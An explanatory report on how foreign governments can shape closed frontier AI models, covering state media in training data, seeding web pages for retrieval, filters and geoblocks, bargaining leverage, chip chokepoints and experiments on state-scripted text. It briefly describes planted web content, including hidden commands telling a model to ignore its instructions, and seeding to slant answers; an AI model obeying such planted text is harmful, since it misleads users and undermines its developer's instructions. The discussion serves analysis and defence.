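# How foreign governments can influence closed frontier AI models

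## What a foreign government could change in a closed model

Training a large language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, which store the patterns the model uses to produce text. Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter a copy. A closed frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and its developer, the company that trained it, keeps the weights private. Everyone else uses the model through services from the developer or its partners, such as a chatbot like ChatGPT or a paid connection (an API) that lets other firms build the model into their own products.

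People use closed frontier models all over the world, but each developer has one home state, the government with primary legal authority over it. Any other government is a foreign state, whether friendly or hostile to the home state. Foreign states have reasons to care about the answers their citizens get from a model, the answers everyone else gets about those states, and whether they can keep using the model. How far they can act on those reasons depends partly on leverage, the ability to make a developer do what it would not otherwise have done.

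Late in 2026 the strongest closed models are American. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in California. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London, which gives Britain some legal authority over it, but its parent company is American. Meta and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, are also American. China has DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, but Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so those models are not closed in the sense used here. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said China was about six months behind, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Smaller developers elsewhere include Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) lists both among the companies that governments were backing.

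Which governments count as foreign depends on where the developer is based. For a DeepSeek or Mistral model, the US government is a foreign one. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. DeepSeek obeys its home government when it complies, whereas the same demand to OpenAI would come from a foreign government. Most of the evidence concerns American models, so in practice the foreign government is usually in Beijing, Moscow, Brussels or another capital without direct authority over the company's head office. Washington does have that authority, and *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes a US government that is now curtailing access to the most advanced models for businesses, governments and individuals abroad.

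### One question, from user to answer

Suppose a student in Malaysia asks an American chatbot, in Chinese, "Is Taiwan part of China?" Beijing cares about the answer but has no legal power over which services operate in Malaysia. The Malaysian government has that power, though it perhaps cares less about the answer.

Pretraining shaped part of the answer months earlier. In this first and largest stage of training, the model learned to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, much of it copied from the open web. If most Chinese-language pages about Taiwan take one position, the model gets a lot of practice at continuing text that takes that position. A government can influence this material by publishing a lot of it or by punishing people who publish anything else. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European language model, reports that Russian law suppresses content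 that contradicts official narratives, so Russian web text on those topics tends to carry a single state-endorsed view. The model's developers filtered their Russian data by topic for this reason. Publishing a text does not guarantee that a model will learn from it, because the developer chooses the training data.

The next stage is post-training, in which the developer trains the model further to shape how it answers, refuses and presents itself. Here the company decides whether the model answers a question about Taiwan with a flat statement, a survey of positions or a polite evasion. OpenAI trains its models towards its published *Model Spec* (2025), a long document on how they should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the models do not fully match it: training lags behind revisions, training cannot cover every situation, and a model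 can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. A foreign state that persuaded a developer to change its policy on Taiwan might therefore get only part of the change it wanted.

When the student submits the question, the developer can add written instructions, called a system message, which the user normally does not see. OpenAI ranks all instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and nothing in a conversation can override them. System rules come next, which only OpenAI can set and which may vary with the product or the user's age. Then come instructions from businesses that build on the model (the document calls them "developers"), the user's requests, and finally guidelines, which context can override without an explicit instruction. Web pages and other quoted material have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it.

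A foreign government has no level of its own in this order. To change the top two levels, it has to get OpenAI to change them. If it becomes a customer, it can write instructions at the business level, but those govern only the service it builds. It can also publish web pages, which rank last.

OpenAI has also promised that in its own consumer products, localisation (fitting a model to one country's language, law or norms) will never override anything above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". That exception matters because a foreign state can demand legal compliance. The company commits to being open about significant changes it makes because of local law, and says it will never use system messages in those products to deliberately compromise objectivity. It encourages API customers to follow the same principles but does not require them to. These terms come from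 the October 2025 version; OpenAI revised the document again on 29 October 2026 and reorganised it around five values, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

The chatbot may also search the web before it answers and use the pages it finds, which is called retrieval. Web pages rank low among the sources whose instructions the model follows, and this helps defend against hidden commands, such as a line of text telling the model to ignore its instructions. It protects much less against false information, because the purpose of searching is to use what the pages say. The defence against commands also has limits. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an October 2025 clarification that a model may sometimes treat relevant search or tool results as having implicit authority, when this fits what the user wants. A planted page about Taiwan would compete with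 thousands of others. It would have more influence in a data void, a topic with few reliable pages.

The answer may pass through an output filter before it reaches the student. This is a separate check that blocks or alters requests or answers without changing the model's weights, and the developer can apply it in one country only. The student may also be unable to open the chatbot at all. The developer can geoblock Malaysia, meaning switch off the service for users there, or the Malaysian authorities can block it themselves. The developer's home government can also end access, as the US government did in June 2026 with a model that customers were already using. That was the first such case, according to the research firm Gartner in Axios.

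### Which channel reaches which point

Foreign governments have several channels of influence, and few of them reach more than two or three of these points.

| Channel | Where it mainly acts | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| State media and domestic censorship | Pretraining text, retrieval | Official text fills the web in a given language while rival text disappears |
| Seeding (publishing text online so that AI systems will pick it up) | Retrieval, pretraining text | Pages rank well where little else exists, or enter a web copy used in training |
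| Court orders and regulation | Output filters, availability | The developer complies in that country, or withdraws |
| Access agreements | Post-training, instructions, testing before release | The developer consents |
| Investment and hosting | The developer's business decisions; availability | The state offers money, power or data centres and may attach terms |
| Theft and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) | Who can use the capability | A copy or imitation appears; the original stays as it was |
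| Tampering | The weights, in principle | An insider or intruder alters the model or its training |

A court in one country can order a company to stop showing certain answers to people in that country. The developer has good reason to comply by adding a filter, because retraining the model would cost far more and would change the answers for everyone else. Some laws also affect training data. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, investors, academics and civil society groups, lists several in its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*: European copyright duties, French and Italian actions over personal data, and a Chinese rule that training sets embody "core socialist values". Such laws may affect users in other countries, because a developer that removes material from its training data usually removes it for every user.

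That brief sorts government action into five types (binding law, non-binding guidance, investment, purchasing and informal pressure) and considers each at three stages: infrastructure, development and deployment. It covers both home and foreign governments, and none of the five types includes theft or tampering. Its account of informal pressure is still useful for the foreign case. A government can push a company to change its model without issuing an order, by threatening to regulate it or withhold some benefit. This pressure can target anything the developer controls. Whether the developer gives way depends on what each side stands to lose.

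The table omits government demands for user data, which are common. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) separates these demands, which include requests to identify whoever typed a particular prompt, from demands to restrict what a model produces. A request for data doesn't change the model's answers, but it could affect what people dare to ask.

### Four ways to measure influence

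Because these channels differ so much, the rest of the comparison uses the same four measures for each: how many users the influence reaches, how long it lasts, how precisely the state can aim it, and whether outsiders can detect it.

Some changes affect far more people than others. Pretraining text can affect anyone who asks about its subject, in any country, including people using products that other firms have built on the model. The effect may be stronger in one language than in others. A planted web page affects only users whose questions trigger a search that finds it. A national filter applies only within that country, and a filter on a consumer chatbot need not cover API customers.

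How long a change lasts depends on how easily the developer can undo it. In January 2026 OpenAI changed the default personality of one of its models by rewriting the system message, which required no new model. An instruction inserted that way can be removed just as quickly. Changes made in post-training can also be brief. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a model update less than a week after releasing it because its monitoring had detected more flagged content. Models are also replaced quickly. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, and conversations begun with it continued on its successors. Pretraining text is harder to remove because the developer would have to find it among billions of pages. If the developer does not find it, the same pages can be used to train later models.

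The methods tend to rank in the opposite order on precision. A state that orders a filter can specify the topic, the country and even the forbidden phrase, while one that floods the web with favorable news cannot know which articles a developer will keep or how they will affect a model's answers to unexpected questions. Seeding falls in between because its author can choose the topic and write for likely searches but cannot control how the results are ranked.

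A block is obvious to any user who encounters it. A refusal is also visible, though its cause may not be. A slight slant in a fluent, well-sourced answer is very hard for a single user to notice, which makes it attractive to a government that would rather not appear involved.

### Intention, and the difficulty of proof

A government can influence a closed model without intending to. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct control, through ownership, regulation or adjustment of a model after training, from indirect influence, in which state control of the media shapes the text that models learn from. A government that controls its media may be thinking only of its own citizens. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the same researchers write that governments may shape training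 data "inadvertently", and that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence model outputs. They expect governments to try in future.

Taiwan offers a small example of such a by-product. In 2023, its national academy tested its own language model and asked it for the date of National Day. The model answered 1 October, which is China's National Day. The developers blamed unexpected uses and the model's tendency to invent things. Chavez thinks training data from China probably made the problem worse, which could have happened without any action by the Chinese government.

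By-products of this sort can reach more people than any deliberate campaign, so they belong in this report. They are not leverage, because the developer has not yielded to anyone and the state may not know that it has had an effect. A state that does know can start to exploit the effect deliberately through the same newspapers and web pages, and nothing in their text would show the change.

This is one reason proof from outside is hard. Another is that several causes can produce the same answer. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies all at once, and that these are hard to separate in a closed model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, asks whether a Chinese developer might have tuned its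 model's English answers to carry Beijing's message abroad. The paper calls this idea speculative and says it cannot be distinguished from the alternatives.

With an open model and known training data, a researcher can add or remove text, retrain the model and compare the results. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model. They do not have the weights, do not know what the model was trained on, and often cannot see the instructions attached to a conversation. They can ask the same question in different languages, from different countries or on different dates, and try to infer from the answers what influenced the model. Waight and colleagues therefore ran several kinds of study, "none of which individually could definitively prove our claim", they wrote in Good Authority.

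Asking the model why it answered as it did does not help. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns that such explanations are unreliable even when they sound confident. The developer would know more, at least about any government requests it had received, but companies and governments often keep those requests secret.

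## What theory predicts about a foreign government's bargaining power

To get a developer to change its model, a foreign government usually has to make refusing worse for the company than agreeing. It can threaten the company's sales if it controls access to customers the company wants to keep, or the company's supplies if firms on its territory make something that is hard to buy elsewhere. Lawyers and political scientists had theories about both kinds of pressure before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and much of that work applies to chatbots, with some exceptions.

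### Why one market's rules can spread

The Brussels Effect is the spread of one large market's rules to other countries because companies find it cheaper to follow a single standard than to run two product lines. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described it in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), with the European Union as the main case. The EU does not need a treaty for this, because many companies follow its rule everywhere even though it covers only sales in Europe. They would often prefer a laxer rule, but they would lose more by giving up the European market than by complying.

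Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the same argument, lists five conditions that have to hold. A chatbot meets some of them better than others.

A government has bargaining power only if its market is large compared with the company's sales elsewhere. An EU directive on recycling cars changed what Korean and Japanese carmakers did, but it had little effect on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe. Similarly, a government has little to threaten a chatbot company with if the company earns nothing in its country. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so the Chinese government cannot take Chinese subscribers away from them. Google is more exposed to governments in general, because it also sells advertising, phones and cloud computing.

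The government also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. Punishment can be slow even in Europe. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a 2021 finding by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that 98% of the major privacy cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. Compliance is also hard to check in chatbots because a model can answer the same question differently each time, so an official learns very little from one acceptable answer to a forbidden question.

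For a government's rules to spread abroad, they have to be stricter than those elsewhere. A cosmetics firm that meets the toughest chemical standard also meets the weaker ones, so it can follow that standard everywhere. This logic works for some AI rules, such as a duty to test a model before release, but it works badly for political answers. If Beijing wants a chatbot to call Taiwan part of China and Taipei wants the opposite, neither demand is a stricter version of the other. Bradford considers cases where two governments are each stricter on a different point, and says a company that cannot separate its markets may end up meeting both. For a chatbot, that would mean declining to discuss anything forbidden in any important market. It would refuse more questions worldwide, and no government would get its own position adopted.

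A foreign government has bargaining power only if the customers in its market cannot move away to avoid its rules. Bradford contrasts consumers, who will not emigrate to avoid a product rule, with capital, which can leave quickly. Chatbot users will not emigrate either, but some can disguise their location with a virtual private network or run an openly published model on their own machines, so a national rule on chatbots is easier to evade than one on toys.

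Finally, the product must be hard to split by market. Bradford says the obstacle can be legal, technical or economic. It was legal when the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, which ended the whole merger because two companies cannot merge in only one country. It was technical when Google could not easily isolate its European data and changed its practices worldwide. It was economic when Dow Chemical announced that all its production would follow the EU's chemical rules, wherever it sold the product. DVDs, by contrast, can be split by market because region codes let film distributors sell different versions in different places.

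Bradford also points out that technical obstacles may not last, since companies have a reason to invent ways around them. Chatbot developers already have several such workarounds.

### Where a chatbot can be split

Three months before ChatGPT's release, Siegmann and Anderljung applied Bradford's ideas to the draft EU AI Act. They describe how a company facing a new rule decides whether to stay in the market and, if it stays, whether to sell one product everywhere or a separate version for that market. The second decision depends heavily on how early in production the two versions would have to diverge. They call an early divergence "early forking".

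A rule about training data forces an early fork, in which the company would have to collect different text and train another model on it. The company would pay twice for the most expensive part of the work and lose economies of scale, because one trained model normally supports many products. A rule that a chatbot must say it is a machine requires only a late fork, because the company can add a line to the screen for users whose internet address is in Europe. Tesla similarly used a software update to reduce its cars' Autopilot features in Europe but not elsewhere.

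A developer can also add output filters and national system messages after training a model, so these are the easiest parts to vary by country. Fine-tuning a separate version for a country costs more but still reuses the original pretraining, which is the hardest part to vary.

A company may apply one region's rules worldwide even when a separate version for that region would cost little. Google and Facebook did this with the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech, although they could have limited it to Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung use this case to show how a few dominant firms can coordinate so that none loses customers to a less restricted rival. They also expect some customers to object to double standards, but some costs, such as paying human moderators, to rise with the number of users covered. Restrictions on hate speech had support in many countries, whereas a ban on criticising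 one country's ruler has little support elsewhere. A developer that applied such a ban worldwide would annoy its other users and gain nothing from it.

They think a "Beijing Effect" is less likely than a Brussels one because companies often already make separate products for China. Chinese rules could still reach users abroad through products Chinese firms export.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes the choice clearer. A developer earns $50 billion a year, and a government orders it to change how its model answers questions on some subject. If the developer defies the order, there is a 50% chance that the government blocks the service for a year. If it changes the model for everyone, it loses 1% of its revenue in the rest of the world, because some users there dislike the change. The table compares three governments.

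| | Country with 2% of revenue | Country with 0.5% of revenue | Bloc with 20% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue there | $1bn | $250m | $10bn |
| Expected loss from defying | $500m | $125m | $5bn |
| Cost of complying only there | $20m (a filter) | Not possible | $800m (a second model) |
| Cost of a worldwide change | $490m | About $498m | $400m |
| Cheapest choice | Filter locally | Defy | Change the model for everyone |

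The 2% country gets the change it ordered within its borders, and users elsewhere are unaffected. The 0.5% country has asked for something that no filter can deliver, such as the removal of certain texts from the training data. Its whole market is worth less than the cost of changing the model worldwide, so the developer risks not complying. The bloc has also imposed a duty that a filter cannot meet, but its market is too valuable for the developer to defy it, and one altered model costs less than two. The developer therefore changes the model worldwide, which makes the bloc the only one of the three to produce a Brussels Effect.

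Without the filter, defying the 2% country would cost the developer $500 million and changing the model for the whole world would cost $490 million, so it would narrowly choose to change the model. With these numbers, the tipping point is a country that provides just under 2% of revenue. With a $20 million filter, the developer does better to comply locally than to defy any country worth more than $40 million a year, or 0.08% of its revenue. Cheap filters therefore give small governments local influence they could not otherwise get, while protecting everyone else from the demands of larger governments.

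The result also depends on the 1% figure. If users elsewhere would barely notice a change, applying it to them might cost only 0.01% of the revenue from outside the 2% country, or $4.9 million. That is less than the cost of the filter, so the developer would make the change everywhere. A slight rewording about a minor border dispute could spread this way, but a conspicuous refusal would not.

The example leaves out fines. The draft AI Act allowed fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious violations, which would be $3 billion here. The bloc could probably collect that much, but the country with 2% of the company's turnover probably could not, because a company would rather leave a $1 billion market than pay $3 billion a year to stay. A large fine adds little to a small country's leverage unless the company has staff, offices or money there.

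The arithmetic also treats each order as a separate event, but other governments are watching. A hundred filters at $20 million each would cost $2 billion, so a developer might defy one order that would be cheap to follow in order to discourage 99 more. The arithmetic also covers only financial incentives. Some developers may refuse on principle, or comply with orders that make no financial sense because an executive wants to be on good terms with a government.

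### Chokepoints in the supply of chips

A government that can withhold few customers may still control something the AI industry needs. Farrell and Newman (2019) call the general idea weaponised interdependence. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

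Farrell and Newman argue that businesses tend to join whichever hub in an economic network already has the most connections, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. Nobody designs these hubs as weapons, but a state with authority over one can use it to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or to cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman distinguish this power from the power of a large market and from one country's dependence on another for a particular good.

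The main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it served about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government used SWIFT records to find organisations financing terrorism. In 2012 the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks, according to Lawfare.

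To do this, a state needs legal or physical control over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that control. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States could get information from the large internet companies but lacked the institutions to make them cut other countries off. The United States has since found a way to do this for AI models through export controls, which it used on two Anthropic models in June 2026. The developers' home state therefore controls the most obvious chokepoint in AI.

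Foreign states hold other chokepoints further up the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. These machines are difficult to copy, and *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) discusses the obstacles that remain even for a country that obtains one. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the specialised memory used with them. These links sit one after another, unlike the hubs in some networks, so a stoppage at any one would eventually hold up the rest.

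No government is publicly known to have used any of these chokepoints to change what a model says. The closest thing is a proposal by the Dutch commentator Arend Jan Boekestijn. In December 2026, he argued in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* that Europe should stop supplying ASML machines to the United States unless Europe gets access to advanced American models. If that fails, he wants Europe to talk to China. His proposal is not Dutch policy, and he is asking for access to the models rather than changes to what they say.

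No government has tried such a threat, partly because it would hurt other companies before it hurt AI developers. ASML sells to chipmakers, who sell to chip designers, who sell to cloud companies and AI developers. The machines chipmakers already have would keep working for some time, so OpenAI might not feel a Dutch embargo for months or years. Meanwhile, ASML would lose sales, and everyone else who uses advanced chips would suffer, including Europeans. Taiwan and South Korea also depend on the United States for their defence. A government might take these risks to protect its economy or security, but it seems very unlikely to take them over a chatbot's account of a territorial dispute. A developer that does not believe the threat has no reason to yield to it.

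Recent pressure over chipmaking has mostly come from the United States. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister told parliament in November that the government opposed the bill's reach beyond US borders and would consider countermeasures with the EU if it passed. Ma writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but takes these details from Bloomberg and Reuters. The episode suggests that a supplier state will consider retaliating when its leading company is in danger, and shows that the United States can threaten the holder of a chokepoint.

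### The home state can make a counter-offer

The home state can also reward or punish the developer, and usually has more ways to do so, such as contracts, tax, export licences and criminal law. One view is that a foreign government therefore has no real leverage, because the home state can outbid any offer or forbid any concession.

The bloc in the worked example shows how far this objection applies. The developer was going to change its model for everyone, at a cost of $400 million. Suppose the home government threatens to cancel contracts if it does. Once the threatened loss exceeds $400 million, the developer would do better to build a second model for the bloc, at $800 million. Defying the bloc has an expected cost of $5 billion, so to prevent the second model as well, the home government would have to threaten a loss of more than $4.2 billion for building it. The home government therefore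 needs a much smaller threat to stop a foreign rule from spreading than to stop the developer from obeying it locally. It also cares more about the spread, because its own citizens would see the effects.

An outright legal ban would be more effective than a threat to cancel contracts, but it would also harm the home state. Washington wants other countries to adopt American AI. In June 2026 a US official announced that 35 countries had signed a declaration under Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a bloc for AI and chips, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. The same official called efforts to build homegrown AI infrastructure "backward and counterproductive". But Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, told Axios that the controls on Anthropic's models would probably push much of the world, at least on the margin, towards openly published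 Chinese models. Forbidding developers to adapt their products to local law would add to that push.

Good substitutes give a foreign government more bargaining power, because blocking an American chatbot does less harm when people in the country have something else to use. In the example, the chance of a block would rise above 50%. If the substitutes are poor, the government might hesitate because a block would anger users and disrupt businesses, and this dependence gives the developer leverage.

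Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, a paper from the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), include this sort of dependence in a broader framework. In it, states and AI companies can each strengthen or weaken the other by political, economic or technical means. Singh and Reuel object to treating the two only as opponents. A state can pay for data centres or deny a company electricity. A company can help a government with surveillance, or threaten to move away if the rules get too strict. They give Singapore as an example of possible dependence, since technology made up 17.7% of its economy in 2024 and its success is tied to the decisions of global firms.

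In the worked example, the government can only threaten, but the framework also covers what governments can offer. The same government may subsidise a developer's data centre while investigating its chatbot. The framework does not separate home states from foreign ones, though the distinction matters in its own case studies. In the two cases where states and companies strengthen each other, DeepSeek with China and American developers with the second Trump administration, the companies are dealing with their home governments. The example of a state weakening companies is the EU, whose rules fall heavily on American firms. Four cases chosen as illustrations are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that home states have more to offer, while foreign states rely more on restrictions.

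Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no measurements of power, focus on the largest powers and leave out countermeasures. Leaving out countermeasures is a serious gap here, because bargaining consists largely of moves and countermoves. Their framework is more useful for listing what each side might do than for predicting which side will give way.

### What the evidence should show if the theory is right

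When a government issues orders about particular answers, theory predicts that developers will mostly respond with filters, refusals or blocks that apply only in that country. Users elsewhere should still get the old answer. If developers instead remove an answer everywhere after a demand from a minor market, either the change cost them almost nothing or they had a reason other than revenue.

Theory predicts that worldwide changes would come mainly from large markets, and from rules about how developers build and test a model, since those are the hardest to satisfy in one country alone. Even then, a developer would look for a way to confine the change, such as delaying a product in Europe or writing extra documents for European regulators without altering the model. If a small country demanded changes to training, developers would delay, defy the demand or withdraw from the country.

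Theory predicts that states that supply chips, money or electricity will get better access, local investment or a national version of a product more often than they get changes to the answers a model gives users in other countries. One well-documented case of a government trading chips for a change in a model's political content would be strong evidence against this prediction. The absence of such cases is weaker evidence for it, because governments and companies could keep such deals secret.

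The home state should object most to foreign rules that affect its own citizens or its companies' products worldwide, and should mostly tolerate local filters.

Bargaining theory explains only influence that requires the developer's consent. If American models repeat claims from Chinese state media, the likely explanation is their training data, because China provides too little of their developers' revenue for bargaining power to explain it.

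## Experiments on state-written text in training data

State media can influence an American model through its training data only if the data includes state media text, the model learns from that text, and what it learns changes its answers. Waight and colleagues tested these conditions in six linked studies, published in Nature in May 2026. Most of the work concerns China, whose government controls the media closely and produces enough text for researchers to trace.

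### How much state text training sets contain

OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their training data, so the team began with CulturaX, an open collection of web text in many languages. The team compared its 189.5 million Chinese-language documents with two collections of state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government has scripted or curated, whichever outlet publishes it. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, one collection held 530,694 newspaper articles that the researchers had traced to government scripts, and the other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app.

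A page on the project's website, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, explains how the researchers matched documents to state articles. They split every document into overlapping runs of five words and used cosine similarity to measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much these overlapped with the runs in each state article. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two 500-word articles would reach that score if they shared one continuous passage of about 100 words, but not if they shared only a slogan.

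By this test, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, which is about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was far higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, with a peak of 24% for keywords about the Communist Party's plenums. These higher shares matter more than the average because a model's answers about the Party probably depend more on text about the Party than on unrelated text.

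UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* found that only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread through reposts, apps and ordinary web pages. A developer that blocked every known state outlet would still take in most of the text.

A later survey shows how much the counting method matters. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched two other open training sets, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, for state media web addresses and found 118 million articles. State outlets supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages. The figures from Waight and colleagues imply almost the same share (12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%), but the datasets and lists of sites differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

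State outlets supply a much larger share of the text in languages with little text online. Li and colleagues put their share at 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. A large share is not necessarily propaganda. The 7.7% share in Norwegian Nynorsk comes entirely from public broadcasters with editorial independence, whereas government-controlled outlets produced 58.5% of the Uyghur state-media pages. The counts also include media from every government that publishes in a language, so the Uyghur pages may not all come from Chinese state media.

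In the same survey's English data, controlled outlets produced 39% of state-media pages in the 2013 web crawls and 93% in those of 2025. Over the same period, state media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages. Multiplying these shares implies that controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages, while independent public broadcasters fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Most of the recent drop came in 2024, and Li and colleagues attribute it to publishers blocking web crawlers. When independent broadcasters keep their text out of training sets, they increase the relative weight of RT and Xinhua, even if the Russian and Chinese governments do nothing.

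Some of the rise also comes from the labels. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, and the monitor they relied on had just reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America as state-controlled. With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

All these counts describe open datasets, and OpenAI or Anthropic could have noticed the state text and filtered it out of theirs. The matching test can also misclassify pages. It would count a dissident's page that quotes a long official speech in order to attack it, but miss an article that a nervous editor had softened. Waight and colleagues call the measure "not perfect".

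### Whether commercial models learned the text

The researchers tested whether closed models had been trained on the text by looking for signs of memorisation. A model can often continue a passage word for word if it appeared many times in the training data. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of state-coordinated media, gave models the first half of each, and compared the continuation with the real ending, allowing for small differences. They did the same with 1,000 phrases from general Chinese web text.

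Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. They did at least as well on these as on the general web phrases. A model that had never seen a long, distinctive phrase would almost never reproduce its ending, according to *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But official Chinese is formulaic, so a model might guess some endings from similar phrases.

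The result makes it very likely that OpenAI and Anthropic trained on this material, but it doesn't show where they got it or how much they used. A model can memorise a slogan without endorsing it; English-language models, for example, can complete lines from Mein Kampf.

Peer review took almost a year and a half, and most of the models covered in the published article had gone out of use by the time it appeared. The team therefore repeated the main tests on newer models. It tested memorisation on ten, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-Max. According to the project's *Memorization Evidence* page, newer and larger models completed more of the phrases, and they completed state phrases more often than general ones.

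The rise over time is harder to interpret than the difference between the two kinds of phrase. Only the newer models got an instruction to continue the text without comment, because some of them otherwise replied with a linguistic analysis in English. Larger models also memorise more of their training data in general, so a higher rate does not mean that developers are using more state media.

### Adding state text to an open model

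The third study is the only one of the six in which the researchers changed the training data themselves. They gave additional pretraining to Llama 2 13b, an older model whose 13 billion weights Meta had published. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that this model was a good starting point because its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media. A judge then compared each new version with a baseline that had learned to follow instructions but received no extra pretraining.

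One experiment trained a model on 6,400 state-scripted articles and compared its answers with the original model's. When asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, the newly trained model gave the answer more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time. If the articles had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%.

Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text, so the change could have come from Chinese text in general. The team therefore trained other versions on two comparison collections, one of state-controlled media articles that did not follow a script and one of general Chinese web text from CulturaX. Both also made the answers more favourable, according to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, but scripted articles had the strongest effect and general web text the weakest.

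The ranking is good evidence that the content of the scripted articles matters. The weaker effect of the general text is harder to interpret, because the state also influenced that supposedly neutral text. About one document in 60 matched state-coordinated media, and people in China who write online know what the censors delete. The comparison may therefore understate the effect of state control on a model.

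Retraining on 64,000 scripted articles clearly changed the model's answers. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the baseline model said that it is, while the retrained model said that China is a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy".

The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese and Chinese in traditional characters, where the model processes many of the same characters. English answers changed less. State text in one language can therefore influence readers of another, but a government would get much weaker results abroad than at home.

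The 80% figure counts how often the new answer was more favourable, so a slightly warmer answer counts as much as a complete reversal. The extra articles also came at the end of training, and the researchers warn in Good Authority that recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones. OpenAI would mix such articles with trillions of words of other text, then train the model further on how to answer. The experiment shows that scripted news can push a model towards the government's position, but it can't show how far such news has pushed ChatGPT.

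### The same question in Chinese and English

The team could not retrain ChatGPT or Claude, so it asked each model the same question in two languages. If state-written text had influenced a model, the influence should be strongest in Chinese, where that text makes up a larger share of the training data. Comparing one model's answers across languages also holds many other factors constant, including the company, the weights and most of the developer's policies.

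The researchers wrote 18 question templates, such as whether a given person is a good leader, and filled in names to get 828 questions about leaders, countries and institutions. Nine human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which came from a question asked in Chinese. For questions about China, they rated the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to Beijing 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, no different from chance. This control rules out the explanation that GPT-3.5 gives more favourable answers about everyone when asked in Chinese.

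For the larger comparison the team used language models as judges. Osmonbekov gives the results for questions about Chinese leaders and institutions:

| Model | Comparisons in which the answer to the Chinese question was more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

GPT-4o judged the OpenAI models and Claude 3 Opus judged the Anthropic ones, so two models graded their own answers. Bias toward a model's own answers is less of a concern here because both answers in each pair came from the same model. For GPT-3.5, the figure from the model judge is also close to the figure from human raters.

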